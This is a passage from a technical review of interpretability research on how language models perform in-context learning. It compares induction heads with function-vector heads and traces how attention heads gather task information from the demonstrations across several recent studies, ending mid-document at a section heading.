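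The induction heads are mostly in the early-middle layers, and the FV heads are slightly deeper. In seven of the 12 models, no head ranked in the top 2% for both types. In the other five, the two top-2% lists shared 5% to 15% of their heads. In a model with 1,024 heads, each list has about 20, so the overlap is one to three heads, which is still more than expected by chance. An overlap of zero means little in the smallest model, where the top 2% is a single head.

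Yet the two scores are related. In most models, the FV heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile on the induction score, and the induction heads ranked similarly on the FV score. In a model with 1,024 heads, that is roughly 50th to 100th place, so a typical FV head is not among the 20 strongest induction heads, but it follows the induction pattern more closely than about nine in ten heads.

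This correlation is a problem for ablation experiments. Removing the top 10% of heads by induction score also removes many of the FV heads, so any loss of accuracy could come from removing either group.

### Ablation with exclusion

Yin and Steinhardt used ablation with exclusion to separate the effects of the two kinds of head. When they removed heads by induction score, they spared the top 2% by FV score and removed the next heads in the induction ranking instead. When they removed heads by FV score, they spared the top 2% by induction score.

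Suppose a model has 100 heads, so the top 2% on each score is two heads. In order, the top four heads by induction score are A, B, C and D, and the top three by FV score are C, E and F. We remove three heads at a time and measure few-shot accuracy (the numbers are invented).

| Selection | Heads removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 80% |
| Random | three others | 78% |
| Highest induction scores | A, B, C | 55% |
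| Highest induction scores, sparing C and E | A, B, D | 77% |
| Highest FV scores | C, E, F | 40% |
| Highest FV scores, sparing A and B | C, E, F | 40% |

Removing induction heads A, B and C causes a 25-point loss, but replacing C with D shows that almost all of it came from C, which is also the strongest FV head. Without exclusion, induction heads therefore seem to matter a great deal. Exclusion does not change the FV selection, because neither A nor B was in it.

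Results in real models followed this pattern. Yin and Steinhardt removed between 1% and 20% of the heads by replacing each head's output with its average over the tasks. To keep selection and testing separate, they used 26 tasks to compute the FV scores for this experiment and 19 others to measure accuracy.

When the FV and induction selections could share heads, removing FV heads reduced accuracy more than removing induction heads, which reduced it more than removing random heads. The effects of removing FV heads and induction heads converged as more heads were removed, probably because the two selections overlapped more. When shared heads were excluded, removing induction heads hardly affected accuracy, and in models above one billion parameters it had about the same effect as removing random heads. Removing FV heads still caused large losses, and the gap between the two grew with model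 size. The ranking held when the removed heads' outputs were replaced with zeros or with the output of a random head.

In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, the two groups had similar effects. This may explain part of the disagreement with earlier work, much of which used small models. It can't explain the results of Crosbie and Shutova, who used models with 8 and 20 billion parameters and measured few-shot accuracy. Yin and Steinhardt also suggest that some of the induction heads in that experiment were FV heads too, which is plausible but untested in those two models.

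The tasks also differ. In the *Foo* and *Bar* tasks, the right label has already appeared several times in the prompt, so a head could produce the answer by copying the label that followed a similar example. Copying cannot produce an antonym that is not in the prompt. Induction heads may therefore matter more for classifying inputs under arbitrary labels than for the word-to-word tasks that make up much of the function-vector literature.

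The scores used in the exclusion method further limit the conclusion. The induction score is computed on random tokens and has no built-in connection to few-shot tasks, whereas the FV score already measures a head's effect on few-shot answers. Removing FV heads should do more damage for that reason alone. Testing on separate tasks rules out heads that help only on the tasks used for selection, but it does not remove this advantage.

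The method also counts the shared heads as FV heads when it removes induction heads. If head C helps the model because it attends in the induction pattern, that pattern may matter for few-shot learning even though heads A, B and D do not. The experiment shows that heads with a strong induction score and a weak FV score contribute little, but it does not show whether the FV heads themselves rely on induction-like attention. The attention-blocking results of Crosbie and Shutova suggest that at least some of them might.

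FV scores do not rise with model size, even though removing FV heads does more damage in larger models. The highest scores were in the Pythia models with 1 and 1.4 billion parameters, which have unusually wide heads for their size, and the scores in Llama 2 7B were low. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that head width relative to model size might affect how strong the FV heads are. Consistent with this, adding function vectors to shuffled-label prompts restored most of the few-shot accuracy in every model except Pythia 2.8B, which has narrow heads.

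### Why the two measures of in-context learning disagree

Yin and Steinhardt repeated the exclusion experiment with the measure Olsson and colleagues had used, the drop in loss between the 50th and the 500th token. They averaged it over 10,000 texts and call it the token-loss difference to distinguish it from few-shot accuracy. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, so lower is better, and a larger difference means that the model gains more from the extra context.

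The ranking reversed on this measure. In models with at least 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced the token-loss difference more than removing FV heads did, though the gap narrowed in larger models. In the smallest models, removing either kind had little more effect than removing random heads. Olsson and colleagues' results are therefore compatible with Yin and Steinhardt's, which concern a different ability.

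One reason is that ordinary documents repeat names, phrases and technical terms, so by the 500th token an induction head has many earlier occurrences to copy. These documents contain few lists of worked examples, so a head that extracts a task from demonstrations is useful less often.

The other reason is that the measure is a difference between two losses, so removing heads doesn't change it if both losses rise equally. Suppose an intact model has a loss of 3.0 at the 50th token and 2.6 at the 500th, a difference of 0.4. If removing FV heads raises both losses by 0.3, to 3.3 and 2.9, the difference is still 0.4. If removing induction heads raises the early loss by only 0.05 and the late loss by 0.2, to 3.05 and 2.8, the difference falls to 0.25. In this invented example, removing FV heads raises the loss more at both positions, but only removing induction heads changes the measure.

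*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) reports something close to this in a trained model. It compares three models built on the same 36-layer design and trained on the same 100 billion tokens. The first was an ordinary model with about three billion parameters. The second, a depth-grown model, started with four layers and repeatedly duplicated a block of four until it had 36, with each copy training separately after duplication. The third, a looped model, applied the same eight-layer block twice in each pass, so it had only 28 distinct layers.

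Kapl and colleagues removed heads using the exclusion method of Yin and Steinhardt and found the same split in all three models. Removing FV heads hurt few-shot performance more, while removing induction heads reduced the token-loss difference more. They calculated that difference from the average loss over positions 40 to 60 and 490 to 510 instead of from single tokens. They then plotted how much the loss rose at each position in 4,096-token texts after removing 9% of the heads.

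Beyond the first few tokens, removing FV heads damaged early predictions more than removing induction heads did. The damage from removing FV heads then largely levelled off, while the damage from removing induction heads kept growing with position. In the grown and looped models, induction heads eventually mattered more for predicting later tokens, but in the ordinary model FV heads mattered more throughout. Removing induction heads still reduced the ordinary model's token-loss difference more, because that measure responds to changes between positions and cancels out damage that is the same everywhere. FV heads also help predict ordinary text that contains no demonstrations.

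In all three models, few-shot performance improved during training while the token-loss difference shrank. The difference shrank because the models got better at predicting both early and later tokens, but improved more on the early ones.

Kapl and colleagues found that the balance between function-vector heads and induction heads depends on how the network was built. When they removed larger shares of the induction heads, the grown and looped models lost more few-shot performance than the ordinary one. In the grown model, duplication had spread early induction heads through the layers. Its twelve strongest induction heads descended from four heads in the original four-layer network, and ten came from two of those four, which already had high induction scores before the first duplication.

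The grown model also ended training with higher induction scores, lower FV scores and better few-shot performance than the ordinary model. Evidently, a model can do well at few-shot tasks without high FV scores. But Kapl and colleagues trained each model only once, so some of the differences between models could be due to chance.

The few-shot test replaced the heads' outputs only at the last position of the prompt and at the tokens the model generated, so an induction head could still work normally at earlier tokens such as *cold* or *small*. Results of this kind show that the answer depends little on pure induction heads at the query position, but they don't show whether such heads help to process the demonstrations earlier in the prompt.

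### From induction head to function-vector head

Yin and Steinhardt followed the two groups of heads through training, using eight published checkpoints from each of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, less than 1% of the way through, and their scores rose sharply before levelling off or declining slightly. FV heads appeared at around step 16,000, about 11% of the way through, and their scores then rose gradually until the end.

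Kapl and colleagues also found that FV heads emerge later in training than induction heads. This fits with FV heads performing a more complex computation but doesn't prove it, because a behaviour can also appear late if it is rarely useful in the training text.

Many heads that ended up as strong FV heads had high induction scores earlier in training. They reached those scores at about the same time as the heads that stayed induction heads, and the two groups had comparable scores. The induction scores of the heads that became FV heads then fell as their FV scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no heads that changed in the opposite direction. The heads that finished as induction heads had low FV scores at every checkpoint.

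One of their two conjectures is that induction heads are an early form of FV heads. The model first learns the simple copying pattern, which helps a little with few-shot tasks, and some of the heads later develop into FV heads, which perform the tasks better. This would explain why induction heads turn into FV heads but not the reverse, and why removing the remaining induction heads has so little effect after training. It also fits the timing of few-shot accuracy, which starts to improve when induction heads appear, long before FV heads do, and keeps improving as FV scores rise.

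Some FV heads had low induction scores at every checkpoint, which is evidence against the idea that every FV head starts as an induction head. With only eight checkpoints, a brief induction phase could have gone unnoticed, but in the heads that did change, induction scores stayed high long enough to show up clearly. Induction is probably a common starting point for FV heads but not a necessary one. Yin and Steinhardt suggest testing this directly by suppressing induction heads during training and seeing whether FV heads still form, but they did not run the test.

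The other conjecture is that FV heads combine induction with some further mechanism. A head that appears to change from one type to the other would then perform both functions throughout, and its induction score would fall only because its attention is spread over more purposes. This conjecture accounts for the correlation between the scores. Yin and Steinhardt object that removing FV heads without significant induction scores still seriously reduces few-shot accuracy, although such heads should matter less under this conjecture.

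That objection is weaker than it looks, because the exclusion removes only heads in the top 2% by induction score from the FV selection. An FV head at the 92nd percentile stays in the selection and may still rely partly on induction-like attention. Settling the question would require ablating only the FV heads with induction scores no higher than average, and most models may have too few of them for a clear result. For now, the evidence from training fits the first conjecture somewhat better, mainly because the change goes in only one direction. However, some FV heads have no induction phase, which counts against the conjecture as a complete account.

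### Strengthening the induction pattern during training

If induction heads develop into FV heads, a model with more induction activity might also be better at few-shot tasks. Sabry and Belz (2025) tested something close to this in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*. They trained models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters on ordinary text, and models of the same sizes on text that also contained short artificial snippets. For some models, each snippet was a run of 20 random tokens followed by the same run, which is the pattern the induction score measures. For others, the second run was reversed, or the two kinds of snippet were mixed.

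The snippets were frequent at the start of training and became steadily rarer until they stopped. All models of a given size used the same number of training steps and the same amount of computation, so no benefit could come from extra training.

At the two smaller sizes, training with the snippets produced induction heads two to three layers earlier than ordinary training did, and slightly more of them. Few-shot performance did not improve. On 14 standard benchmarks, the best 0.5-billion-parameter model trained with snippets scored 23.9 and the ordinary one 23.6, a difference within measurement noise. On 19 tasks from Todd and colleagues' collection, results were comparable at the two smaller sizes, but at one billion parameters the model trained on ordinary text was clearly better. The snippets also made the models slightly worse at predicting ordinary text at every size.

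Induction activity and few-shot ability diverged only at the two smaller model sizes. At one billion parameters, the ordinary model had stronger early induction peaks, twice as many selected heads with a positive score (12 against 6), and better results on the function-style tasks, which is the opposite of the paper's general message.

Sabry and Belz then removed the heads with the highest induction scores in each layer, or the same number of random heads. The table shows the relative change in accuracy on the function-style tasks for models trained on ordinary text and models trained with the forward-copying snippets.

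| Model size | Ordinary text, induction heads removed | Ordinary text, random heads removed | Snippets, induction heads removed | Snippets, random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13B | −22.6% | +17.0% | −4.9% | +7.3% |
| 0.5B | −14.6% | −4.2% | −10.3% | +3.8% |
| 1B | −19.5% | −4.0% | −14.5% | −2.6% |

The ordinary models lost the most at all three sizes. Sabry and Belz conclude that training with snippets spreads induction over redundant heads, so no small group is essential, whereas ordinary training concentrates the useful work in fewer heads. The gains of up to 17% after removing random heads suggest the numbers for the smallest model are noisy.

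These losses may not contradict Yin and Steinhardt's finding that removing induction heads hardly matters in larger models. Sabry and Belz did not compute FV scores or exclude any heads from the ablation, so their result resembles the experiment that did not exclude FV heads, in which induction heads also appear important. They selected the top 2% of heads in each layer, with a minimum of one, and a layer in these models has only 12 to 24 heads. If the same minimum applied in the ablation, it removed 4% to 8% of all heads in the model, which could easily include FV heads.

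The study's models are also at or below the size at which Yin and Steinhardt found that pure induction heads stop mattering, so some of the loss may reflect a real contribution from induction. The study does show that a head's high induction score is poor evidence that the model relies on that head, and a poor guide to how well the model will do on few-shot tasks.

### Induction over abstract roles

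The induction score detects heads that match identical tokens. A head could also match tokens by their role in a pattern, which would be a version of the looser rule that Olsson and colleagues hypothesised. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) identifies heads of this kind in Llama3-70B.

The task has two rules, ABA and ABB. The prompt shows two complete examples of one rule and an incomplete third. With the ABA rule, the prompt could be *lamp river lamp*, *stone cup stone*, *moon grass*, and the right answer is *moon*. The model got 95% of these right. Each example uses new random tokens, so nothing the model learned about the words helps. Literal induction doesn't help either, because neither *moon* nor *grass* appears in the first two examples. A head that matched on the separators between items could only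 copy a word from an earlier example, such as *lamp* or *stone*.

Yang and colleagues propose that the model solves the task in three stages, with a different group of attention heads for each:

- In early layers, *symbol abstraction heads* compare the tokens within each example and mark the last one by its role, for instance as a repeat of the first item.
- In middle layers, *symbolic induction heads* work at the final position of the prompt. They attend to the last item of each complete example and predict the role that should come next.
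- In later layers, *retrieval heads* find the token that has this role in the incomplete example, here *moon*.

To identify the symbolic induction heads, they patched outputs between two prompts with the same answer but different rules. The second prompt for this example would be *river lamp lamp*, *cup stone stone*, *grass moon*. It follows the ABB rule, and its answer is again *moon*, this time because *moon* is the second item. They recorded a head's output at the final position of the ABB prompt and put it into the run on the ABA prompt. If the head carries the word *moon*, nothing should change. If it carries the instruction to repeat the second item, the model should switch to *grass*. They measured the change with the score

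$$s = \big(f(c_1^*)[\textit{grass}] - f(c_1^*)[\textit{moon}]\big) - \big(f(c_1)[\textit{grass}] - f(c_1)[\textit{moon}]\big)$$

where $f(c_1)$ gives the logits on the original ABA prompt and $f(c_1^*)$ the logits after patching. A positive score means that the patch shifted the model towards *grass*, the answer that the transferred role predicts.

A small set of heads in the middle layers had high scores. When Yang and colleagues removed heads in order of score, the probability of the right answer soon fell to zero. When they instead removed low-scoring heads from the same layers, the probability fell to zero only after they had removed almost all the heads.

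Across the model's heads, Yang and colleagues' score for symbolic induction heads had a correlation of 0.82 with the FV score, but only 0.13 with the prefix-matching score. They conclude that the symbolic induction heads are essentially the same heads as the FV heads, and that a function vector might result from induction over abstract variables instead of tokens. This would fit with where the heads are and what they attend to, since both groups are in the middle layers and attend from the final position to the last item of each demonstration.

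Some of the 0.82 correlation could be expected, because Yang and colleagues computed both scores on the same two rules, and both measure how the answer changes after a change to a head's output at the final position. The FV score that Todd and colleagues use averages over many tasks, and the heads with the highest average might differ from the ones that matter for ABA and ABB. The correlation also comes from a single model.

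The outputs of the symbolic induction heads are not fully abstract, either. Yang and colleagues compared these outputs across prompts in which the same token had different roles. Outputs for the same role were mostly similar, but outputs for the same token were also somewhat more alike than they would be if they encoded only roles. Yang and colleagues suggest that this might be one reason language models reason better about some content than other content.

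The low correlation between FV scores and prefix-matching scores is compatible with the 90th to 95th percentiles that Yin and Steinhardt reported. Those percentiles describe only the strongest heads, whereas a correlation over the whole model includes the large majority of heads, which score low on both tests. Yin and Steinhardt chose not to rely on such a correlation for that reason. FV heads can have above-average induction scores even if the two scores are unrelated among most other heads.

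Olsson and colleagues were therefore partly right that a looser form of induction supports more abstract tasks. For the ABA and ABB rules, however, the heads that perform it are mostly different from the ones that copy literal sequences. The clearest remaining difference between the two groups is whether a head matches identical tokens or matches roles. This difference sorts heads well only when they score very high on one test and low on the other. Other heads do some of both, and a head can shift from one behaviour towards the other during training. "Induction head" and "FV head" are best read as names for two behaviours that a single head may combine.

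## How task information is collected from the demonstrations

FV heads attend mostly to the demonstrations' outputs, so earlier heads must already have added information about the task there. In *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025) traced this earlier computation in Google's open Gemma 2 models, mostly in the version with two billion parameters. They found that information first passes between the demonstrations (contextualisation), and heads at the query position then collect the results (aggregation).

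### Circuits between prompt positions

A circuit is a subset of a model's connections that can still do a task when the rest are disabled. Bakalova and colleagues drew their circuits between positions in the prompt. In *hot → cold, big → small, early →*, the positions are the inputs, the outputs, the separators (arrows and commas here, tabs and line breaks in the experiments), the query input and the query position. A word with several tokens counts as one position. An edge from *hot* to *cold* stands for everything that heads in any layer move from the first word to the second. This keeps the diagram small enough to read, but it doesn't show the layer in which each transfer happens.

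To ablate an edge, they ran the model on a corrupted prompt, in which random words replaced every input and output, including the query input. The separators and the number of tokens stayed the same. For the example, this prompt could be *lamp → river, stone → cup, moon →*. They recorded the keys and values at every position and then ran the model on the intact prompt. To cut the edge from *small* to the final arrow, they gave every head at the arrow the key and value recorded at *cup* in place of those at *small*. Heads at other positions still received the original key and value from *small*, so the patch cut only that edge.

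The corrupted prompt has the same layout as the original, so a cut edge still carries the information that the prompt is a list of pairs. The method therefore measures what the words in the demonstrations contribute, separately from the format.

Bakalova and colleagues tested a circuit by cutting every edge outside it and measuring few-shot accuracy on 100 prompts per task. The five tasks were copying a word, capitalising it, putting a verb in the past tense, naming a country's capital and naming an athlete's sport. With ten demonstrations, the full model scored between 88% and 100%.

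### The parallel circuit and the edges it lacks

The simplest candidate circuit has three kinds of edge. Information passes from the input to the output within each demonstration (*hot* to *cold*), from each output to the query position, and from the query input to the query position. Bakalova and colleagues call this the parallel circuit because no demonstration affects any other.

Cho, Kato and colleagues had earlier proposed a similar route in *Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models* (2024). In their account, a model encodes each input text, merges the encoding with its label, and then retrieves the merged representations most similar to the query and copies them. They showed that removing the connections behind these steps hurts the model's performance, which makes the connections important but leaves open whether they are enough.

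The table gives Gemma 2 2B's accuracy with ten demonstrations. The last column is for the circuit that Bakalova and colleagues finally chose for each task.

| Task | Full model | Parallel circuit | Chosen circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 100% | 96% | 96% (parallel only) |
| Past tense | 99% | 93% | 94% |
| Athlete to sport | 91% | 80% | 87% |
| Capitalisation | 99% | 55% | 97% |
| Country to capital | 88% | 41% | 80% |

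The parallel circuit keeps at least 85% of the full model's accuracy on three tasks, but less than 60% of it on capitalisation and country–capital.

Bakalova and colleagues then added groups of edges between different demonstrations, one group at a time. Edges from outputs to later outputs raised accuracy on capitalisation from 55% to 97%. Edges from inputs to later inputs, including the query input, did not improve accuracy on capitalisation but raised it on country–capital from 41% to 81%. In the chosen circuits, connecting each demonstration to the next was mostly enough, and only capitalisation needed edges from each output to all later outputs. The chosen circuits recovered 90% to 97% of the full model's accuracy.

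These circuits are sufficient, but others would work too. Edges from outputs to later inputs raised country–capital accuracy to 82%, as much as input-to-input edges did. Bakalova and colleagues preferred the input-to-input edges because they create fewer possible paths and are easier to interpret. The intact model may well use both.

With ten demonstrations, the same circuits recovered at least 90% of full accuracy in the 9B and 27B versions of Gemma 2. On country–capital, the parallel circuit alone scored 78% and 80% in these models, much better than in the small one, while the full models scored about 90%. On capitalisation, the parallel circuit scored only 16% and 34%. Larger models therefore need contextualisation less for country–capital, but not for capitalisation.

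To find the heads behind the edges, Bakalova and colleagues estimated each head's importance from gradients and pruned the least important ones. The contextualising edges were mostly in the lower half of the layers, and the aggregating edges in the middle and upper layers. They also ran Todd and colleagues' test separately for each task and took the top ten heads as FV heads. Most of these were in the circuit and carried information from the demonstrations' outputs to the query position.

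There were exceptions. On capitalisation, four of the ten read only from the query input or the query position itself, so they seem to process information already there. On country–capital, one FV head in layer 12 also moved information from one demonstration's output to the next, which its FV score doesn't reflect.

### What the edges carry

An edge can matter because it carries a particular word, the relation between two words, or only the kind of word. Bakalova and colleagues distinguished these possibilities by changing one property of the demonstrations at a time. They recorded keys and values on the changed prompt and used them in only one type of edge, leaving the rest of the circuit unchanged.

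For the aggregation edges in the country–capital task, they used three kinds of replacement:

- Other correct pairs, such as *Montenegro → Podgorica*, left accuracy intact.
- Mismatched pairs of the right type, such as *France → London*, made the model fail.
- Random words in place of the countries or the capitals also destroyed the model's performance.

The aggregation edges therefore carry the relation between input and output, and the prediction doesn't depend on which words expressed it. The query position may still contain information about particular words, but later layers don't use it on these tasks.

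The result was the same for copying, capitalisation and the past tense, but on the athlete–sport task mismatched pairs preserved more than 90% of the accuracy. An athlete's name followed by any sport is apparently enough to convey the task. This may explain why models sometimes tolerate wrong labels. It also means the test for FV heads, which relies on shuffled labels, has little to detect on such a task.

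The edges between demonstrations mainly carry information about types. Output-to-output edges carry the expected output type, and sometimes the task itself. When Bakalova and colleagues removed the information about output type in the capitalisation task, the model made more copying errors, which suggests that earlier outputs help the model distinguish capitalising a word from repeating it.

Input-to-input edges carry information about the kind of input, including to the query input. With three demonstrations, the country–capital circuit scored 79%. Replacing the earlier inputs that affected the query input with random words lowered the score to 58%, while replacing them with other countries gave 80%. The state at the query input *Germany* therefore depends partly on the countries before it, and a vector injected at the query position can't reproduce that influence.

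Information also moves from the demonstrations' outputs to the query position when the rule contradicts what the model has learned. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied off-by-one addition, in which every answer is one more than the true sum, in the 9B version of Gemma 2. Patching showed information passing from the demonstrations' answers to the final equals sign, where a few heads may write a "+1" function. The main effects were in layers 32 to 39 of 42, whereas most FV heads in the 2B model were in layers 12 to 17 of 26. The model may therefore need more layers to collect a rule that conflicts with ordinary arithmetic, although the models and methods differ, and this patching analysis was an early exploratory step.

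### Whether attention depends on the query input

The heads at the query position don't select demonstrations by their similarity to the query, as induction heads with approximate matching would. Such heads would attend most to the demonstrations whose inputs resemble the query input, so for *early* they might favour *new → old* over *big → small*. Bakalova and colleagues tested this by replacing either the keys or the attention queries on the aggregation edges with those from other prompts for the same task. Accuracy changed by at most four percentage points on each of the five tasks. The heads may still find the outputs by attending to whatever follows a separator, which resembles induction.

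Arbitrary labels are a different case. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) studied three models of three to four billion parameters, using prompts that label sentences with invented words, such as *foo* for compliments and *bar* for complaints. It found that about twenty heads in the middle layers write the class of each sentence into the label token that follows it. At the query position, about ninety heads in the upper layers compare the class of the new sentence with those stored classes and copy the labels whose classes match.

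Gao and Gao found that the class of a demonstration's sentence determines where the heads attend, and that the heads copy the label. Exchanging *foo* and *bar* throughout a prompt changed the right answer, and in Qwen3-4B 86% of the effect passed through the values at the label tokens in the upper layers. When one demonstration's sentence was instead replaced with a sentence of the other class, about 80% of the effect passed through the keys.

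The two findings are compatible because the tasks require the model to use the demonstrations differently. Every country–capital pair supports the same relation, so the model loses nothing by treating them alike. In the labelling task, half of the demonstrations have the wrong label for any given query, so the model has to choose among them. The output of these heads then depends on the query sentence, which is one reason a single averaged vector may not be enough for such a task.

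Information also passes between demonstrations in the labelling task. Sixteen heads in the early layers detect whether a label has occurred before and contribute to a signal at the query position that makes the later heads read the labels. Without this signal, the later heads put most of their attention on the first token of the prompt and copy nothing useful. Accuracy rose from about 20% with one demonstration per class to 96% with six. Removing the sixteen heads eliminated only about half of the signal, and Gao and Gao don't know where the rest comes from.

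### One prompt's vector as a weighted sum

If each demonstration provides the task separately, the function vector should be roughly the sum of their contributions. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, tested this on six models from the Gemma 2 and Llama 3 families. Where Todd and colleagues averaged over many prompts, they took the outputs of the FV heads on a single prompt and added them up. They then ran the same prompt again but let the query position attend only to demonstration $i$ and the query input. The sum of the FV heads' outputs in this restricted run is the per-demonstration vector $v_i$. They fitted

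$$v_{\text{FV}} \approx w_1 v_1 + w_2 v_2 + \dots + w_n v_n$$

with the same weights for a whole batch of prompts, so $w_2$ is the weight of the second demonstration, whichever words it contains.

In Gemma 2 2B, the fitted sum had a mean cosine similarity of at least 0.925 with the real vector and a mean R² (the share of the vector's variation that the sum reproduces) of at least 0.875. Wang and colleagues injected the fitted sums into zero-shot prompts and recovered most of the accuracy that the real vectors produced.

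An attention head's output is always a weighted average of values, so part of this might be expected. But a head's weights vary from prompt to prompt and change when some demonstrations are hidden, so a single set of weights might not have fit all prompts.

As a control, Wang and colleagues fitted each prompt's vector with per-demonstration vectors from other prompts for the same task. The cosine was still often 0.80 to 0.85, and R² was 0.70 to 0.80. Much of the fit therefore comes from a direction that all prompts for a task share, and only the remaining improvement depends on the particular demonstrations. The sum also approximated the prompt's vector fairly well in a small test with 20 demonstrations, where the cosine ranged from 0.85 to 0.97 over two tasks and two models.

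In an invented example, the task is to give a verb's past tense, and the prompt is *put → put, make → made, let → let, swim →*. *Put* and *let* don't change in the past tense, so their demonstrations also fit copying. Suppose the vectors have two dimensions, one favouring the past tense and the other favouring copying.

| Demonstration | Vector | Equal weights | Weights favouring *make → made* |
|---|---|---|---|
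| *put → put* | (1, 2) | 1/3 | 0.2 |
| *make → made* | (3, 0) | 1/3 | 0.6 |
| *let → let* | (1, 2) | 1/3 | 0.2 |
| Weighted sum | | (1.67, 1.33) | (2.2, 0.8) |

With equal weights, the past tense is only slightly stronger than copying, and the model might well answer *swim*. With more weight on *make → made*, the past tense is almost three times as strong, although none of the three vectors has changed. Real vectors in Gemma 2 2B have 2,304 dimensions, and no single dimension stands for a task.

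### Ambiguous demonstrations

Bakalova and colleagues made the aggregation step harder with prompts of this kind, in which seven of the ten demonstrations used verbs like *put*. The full model still got 95% right, but the parallel circuit fell to 56%, mostly because it copied the query input. Adding edges between neighbouring demonstrations raised the circuit's accuracy to 68%, and a larger set of edges, including some through the separators, raised it to 90%.

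Contextualisation could help in two ways. The demonstration *put → put* might take in information from *make → made* and so also represent the past tense. Alternatively, *make → made* might take in information about its ambiguous neighbours and so influence the result more strongly. Bakalova and colleagues tested both possibilities by replacing what the query position reads from one kind of demonstration with activations recorded on other prompts.

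Replacing what the model reads from the seven ambiguous demonstrations had little effect. Accuracy was 90% before the replacement, 90% with recordings from prompts containing only ambiguous verbs, and 94% with recordings from prompts containing only unambiguous ones. Replacing what it reads from the three unambiguous demonstrations with recordings from prompts containing only unambiguous verbs lowered accuracy to 46%, even though the new recordings also came from correct past-tense pairs. The model therefore represents *make → made* differently when the neighbouring demonstrations are ambiguous, and it depends on that difference to answer correctly.

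This patch replaced keys and values together, so it doesn't show whether the neighbours change how much attention *made* receives or what the heads obtain from it. Wang and colleagues first examined the attention by comparing the intact model with a version without contextualisation, in which they blocked attention between different demonstrations and between the demonstrations and the query input. The query position could still attend to everything.

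On ordinary tasks, the FV heads favoured recent demonstrations, and contextualisation mostly evened this out. On ambiguous tasks, contextualisation concentrated their attention on the informative demonstrations. In one past-tense test, three of the ten demonstrations were unambiguous. Without contextualisation, those three received 32% of the FV heads' attention to the demonstrations, close to the 30% that an even split would have given them. With contextualisation, they received 61%.

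The fitted weights shifted in the same direction. With five past-tense demonstrations, the weights of the two unambiguous ones, the second and fourth, rose from 0.21 and 0.32 to 0.39 and 0.50. The weight of the last, which was ambiguous, fell from 0.35 to about zero. These numbers may be wrong, because the published table of weights gives the same five values for two different tasks under different conditions, so at least one of its entries is probably a mistake.

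On some tasks, such as converting simplified Chinese characters to traditional ones, unambiguous demonstrations attracted more attention even without contextualisation. Wang and colleagues traced this preference to the keys. When they replaced the keys of ambiguous demonstrations with keys recorded from unambiguous ones, the preference largely disappeared, and the heads went back to attending by position.

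### Where the heads look and what they read

Contextualisation could improve the function vector by changing the queries and keys, which determine the attention weights, or by changing the values that the heads collect. To separate these effects, Wang and colleagues extracted function vectors from four versions of each run, covering every combination of queries and keys taken with or without contextualisation and values taken with or without it. They scored each vector by its accuracy on zero-shot prompts, using the best injection layer and strength. The numbers below are invented to show the calculation.

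| | Values without contextualisation | Values with contextualisation |
|---|---|---|
| Queries and keys without contextualisation | 40% | 45% |
| Queries and keys with contextualisation | 70% | 80% |

The total gain from contextualisation is 40 points. Changing where the heads look adds 30 points with the old values and 35 with the new ones, for an average of 32.5. Changing what they read adds 5 points under the old attention and 10 under the new, for an average of 7.5. In general, with $F(a, b)$ as the accuracy when $a$ is 1 for contextualised queries and keys and $b$ is 1 for contextualised values, the contribution of attention is

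$$\phi_{QK} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[F(1,0) - F(0,0)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[F(1,1) - F(0,1)\big]$$

The formula for the values, $\phi_V$, has the same form, and the two contributions always add up to the total gain.

Wang and colleagues tested 180 combinations of model, ambiguous task, number of demonstrations and order. Attention contributed at least five points in 146 of them. The values contributed that much in 56, and attention did too in all but three of those. The contextualised values sometimes made the vector worse. On ordinary tasks, neither contribution reached five points in 48 of 90 combinations.

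That last result is compatible with the large effect of contextualisation on country–capital accuracy that Bakalova and colleagues found, because the two groups measured different things. Bakalova and colleagues measured how well the whole circuit answered, which includes the effect of earlier countries on the state at *Germany*. Wang and colleagues tested the extracted vector on zero-shot prompts, which have no demonstrations to affect the state at the query input. Removing contextualisation can therefore make the model's few-shot answers much worse while leaving the extracted vector almost as good.

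Wang and colleagues also tested which part of the prompt shapes the attention query at the query position. They replaced either the demonstrations or the query input, recorded the resulting attention query, and used it in a run on the original prompt. On most ambiguous tasks, changing the demonstrations moved attention towards the ambiguous demonstrations and lowered the vector's accuracy. Changing the query input mainly reduced the total attention to the demonstrations and affected accuracy less, except on capitalisation, where the query input mattered more. So on most ambiguous tasks, the state at the query position already contains information from the demonstrations when the FV heads compute their attention.

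In a preliminary experiment, attention queries from prompts that repeated each input, repeated each output or reversed the pairs often worked about as well as queries from the correct demonstrations. The queries may only need to indicate the right kind of material, rather than the exact task.

### Demonstrations that contradict one another

Unlike an ambiguous demonstration, which is still consistent with the right task, a wrong demonstration is clear evidence for another task. So if FV heads favour demonstrations that identify a task clearly, that preference alone would not lead them to discount wrong ones.

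Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, tested the effect of conflicting demonstrations on four models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. In one task, the models had to infer a hidden arithmetic operation, although one demonstration followed a different operation. In the other, they had to learn the meanings of made-up words. One corrupted demonstration lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on average and by up to 58. Accuracy fell even when seven of the eight demonstrations were correct.

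When a corrupted demonstration turned Qwen3-4B's right answers on the arithmetic task into wrong ones, 81% of the wrong answers followed the operation in that demonstration. Jiao and colleagues also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read information from the residual stream, and found both the correct and the corrupted operation represented in the middle layers. A weighted sum of the demonstrations' vectors would produce this pattern, since it includes the corrupted demonstration's vector. But the study didn't extract function vectors, so the connection is a conjecture.

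The damage from a corrupted demonstration depended on its position in the prompt, although all the demonstrations were equally informative. Jiao and colleagues found heads in the early and middle layers that attend disproportionately to certain positions, and heads in late layers whose support for the right operation drops when one demonstration is wrong. Disabling a few of these heads improved performance by more than 10%. Aggregation is thus a fairly crude way to resolve conflicts between demonstrations, because a demonstration's influence depends on its position as well as its content.

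### The steps of the pathway

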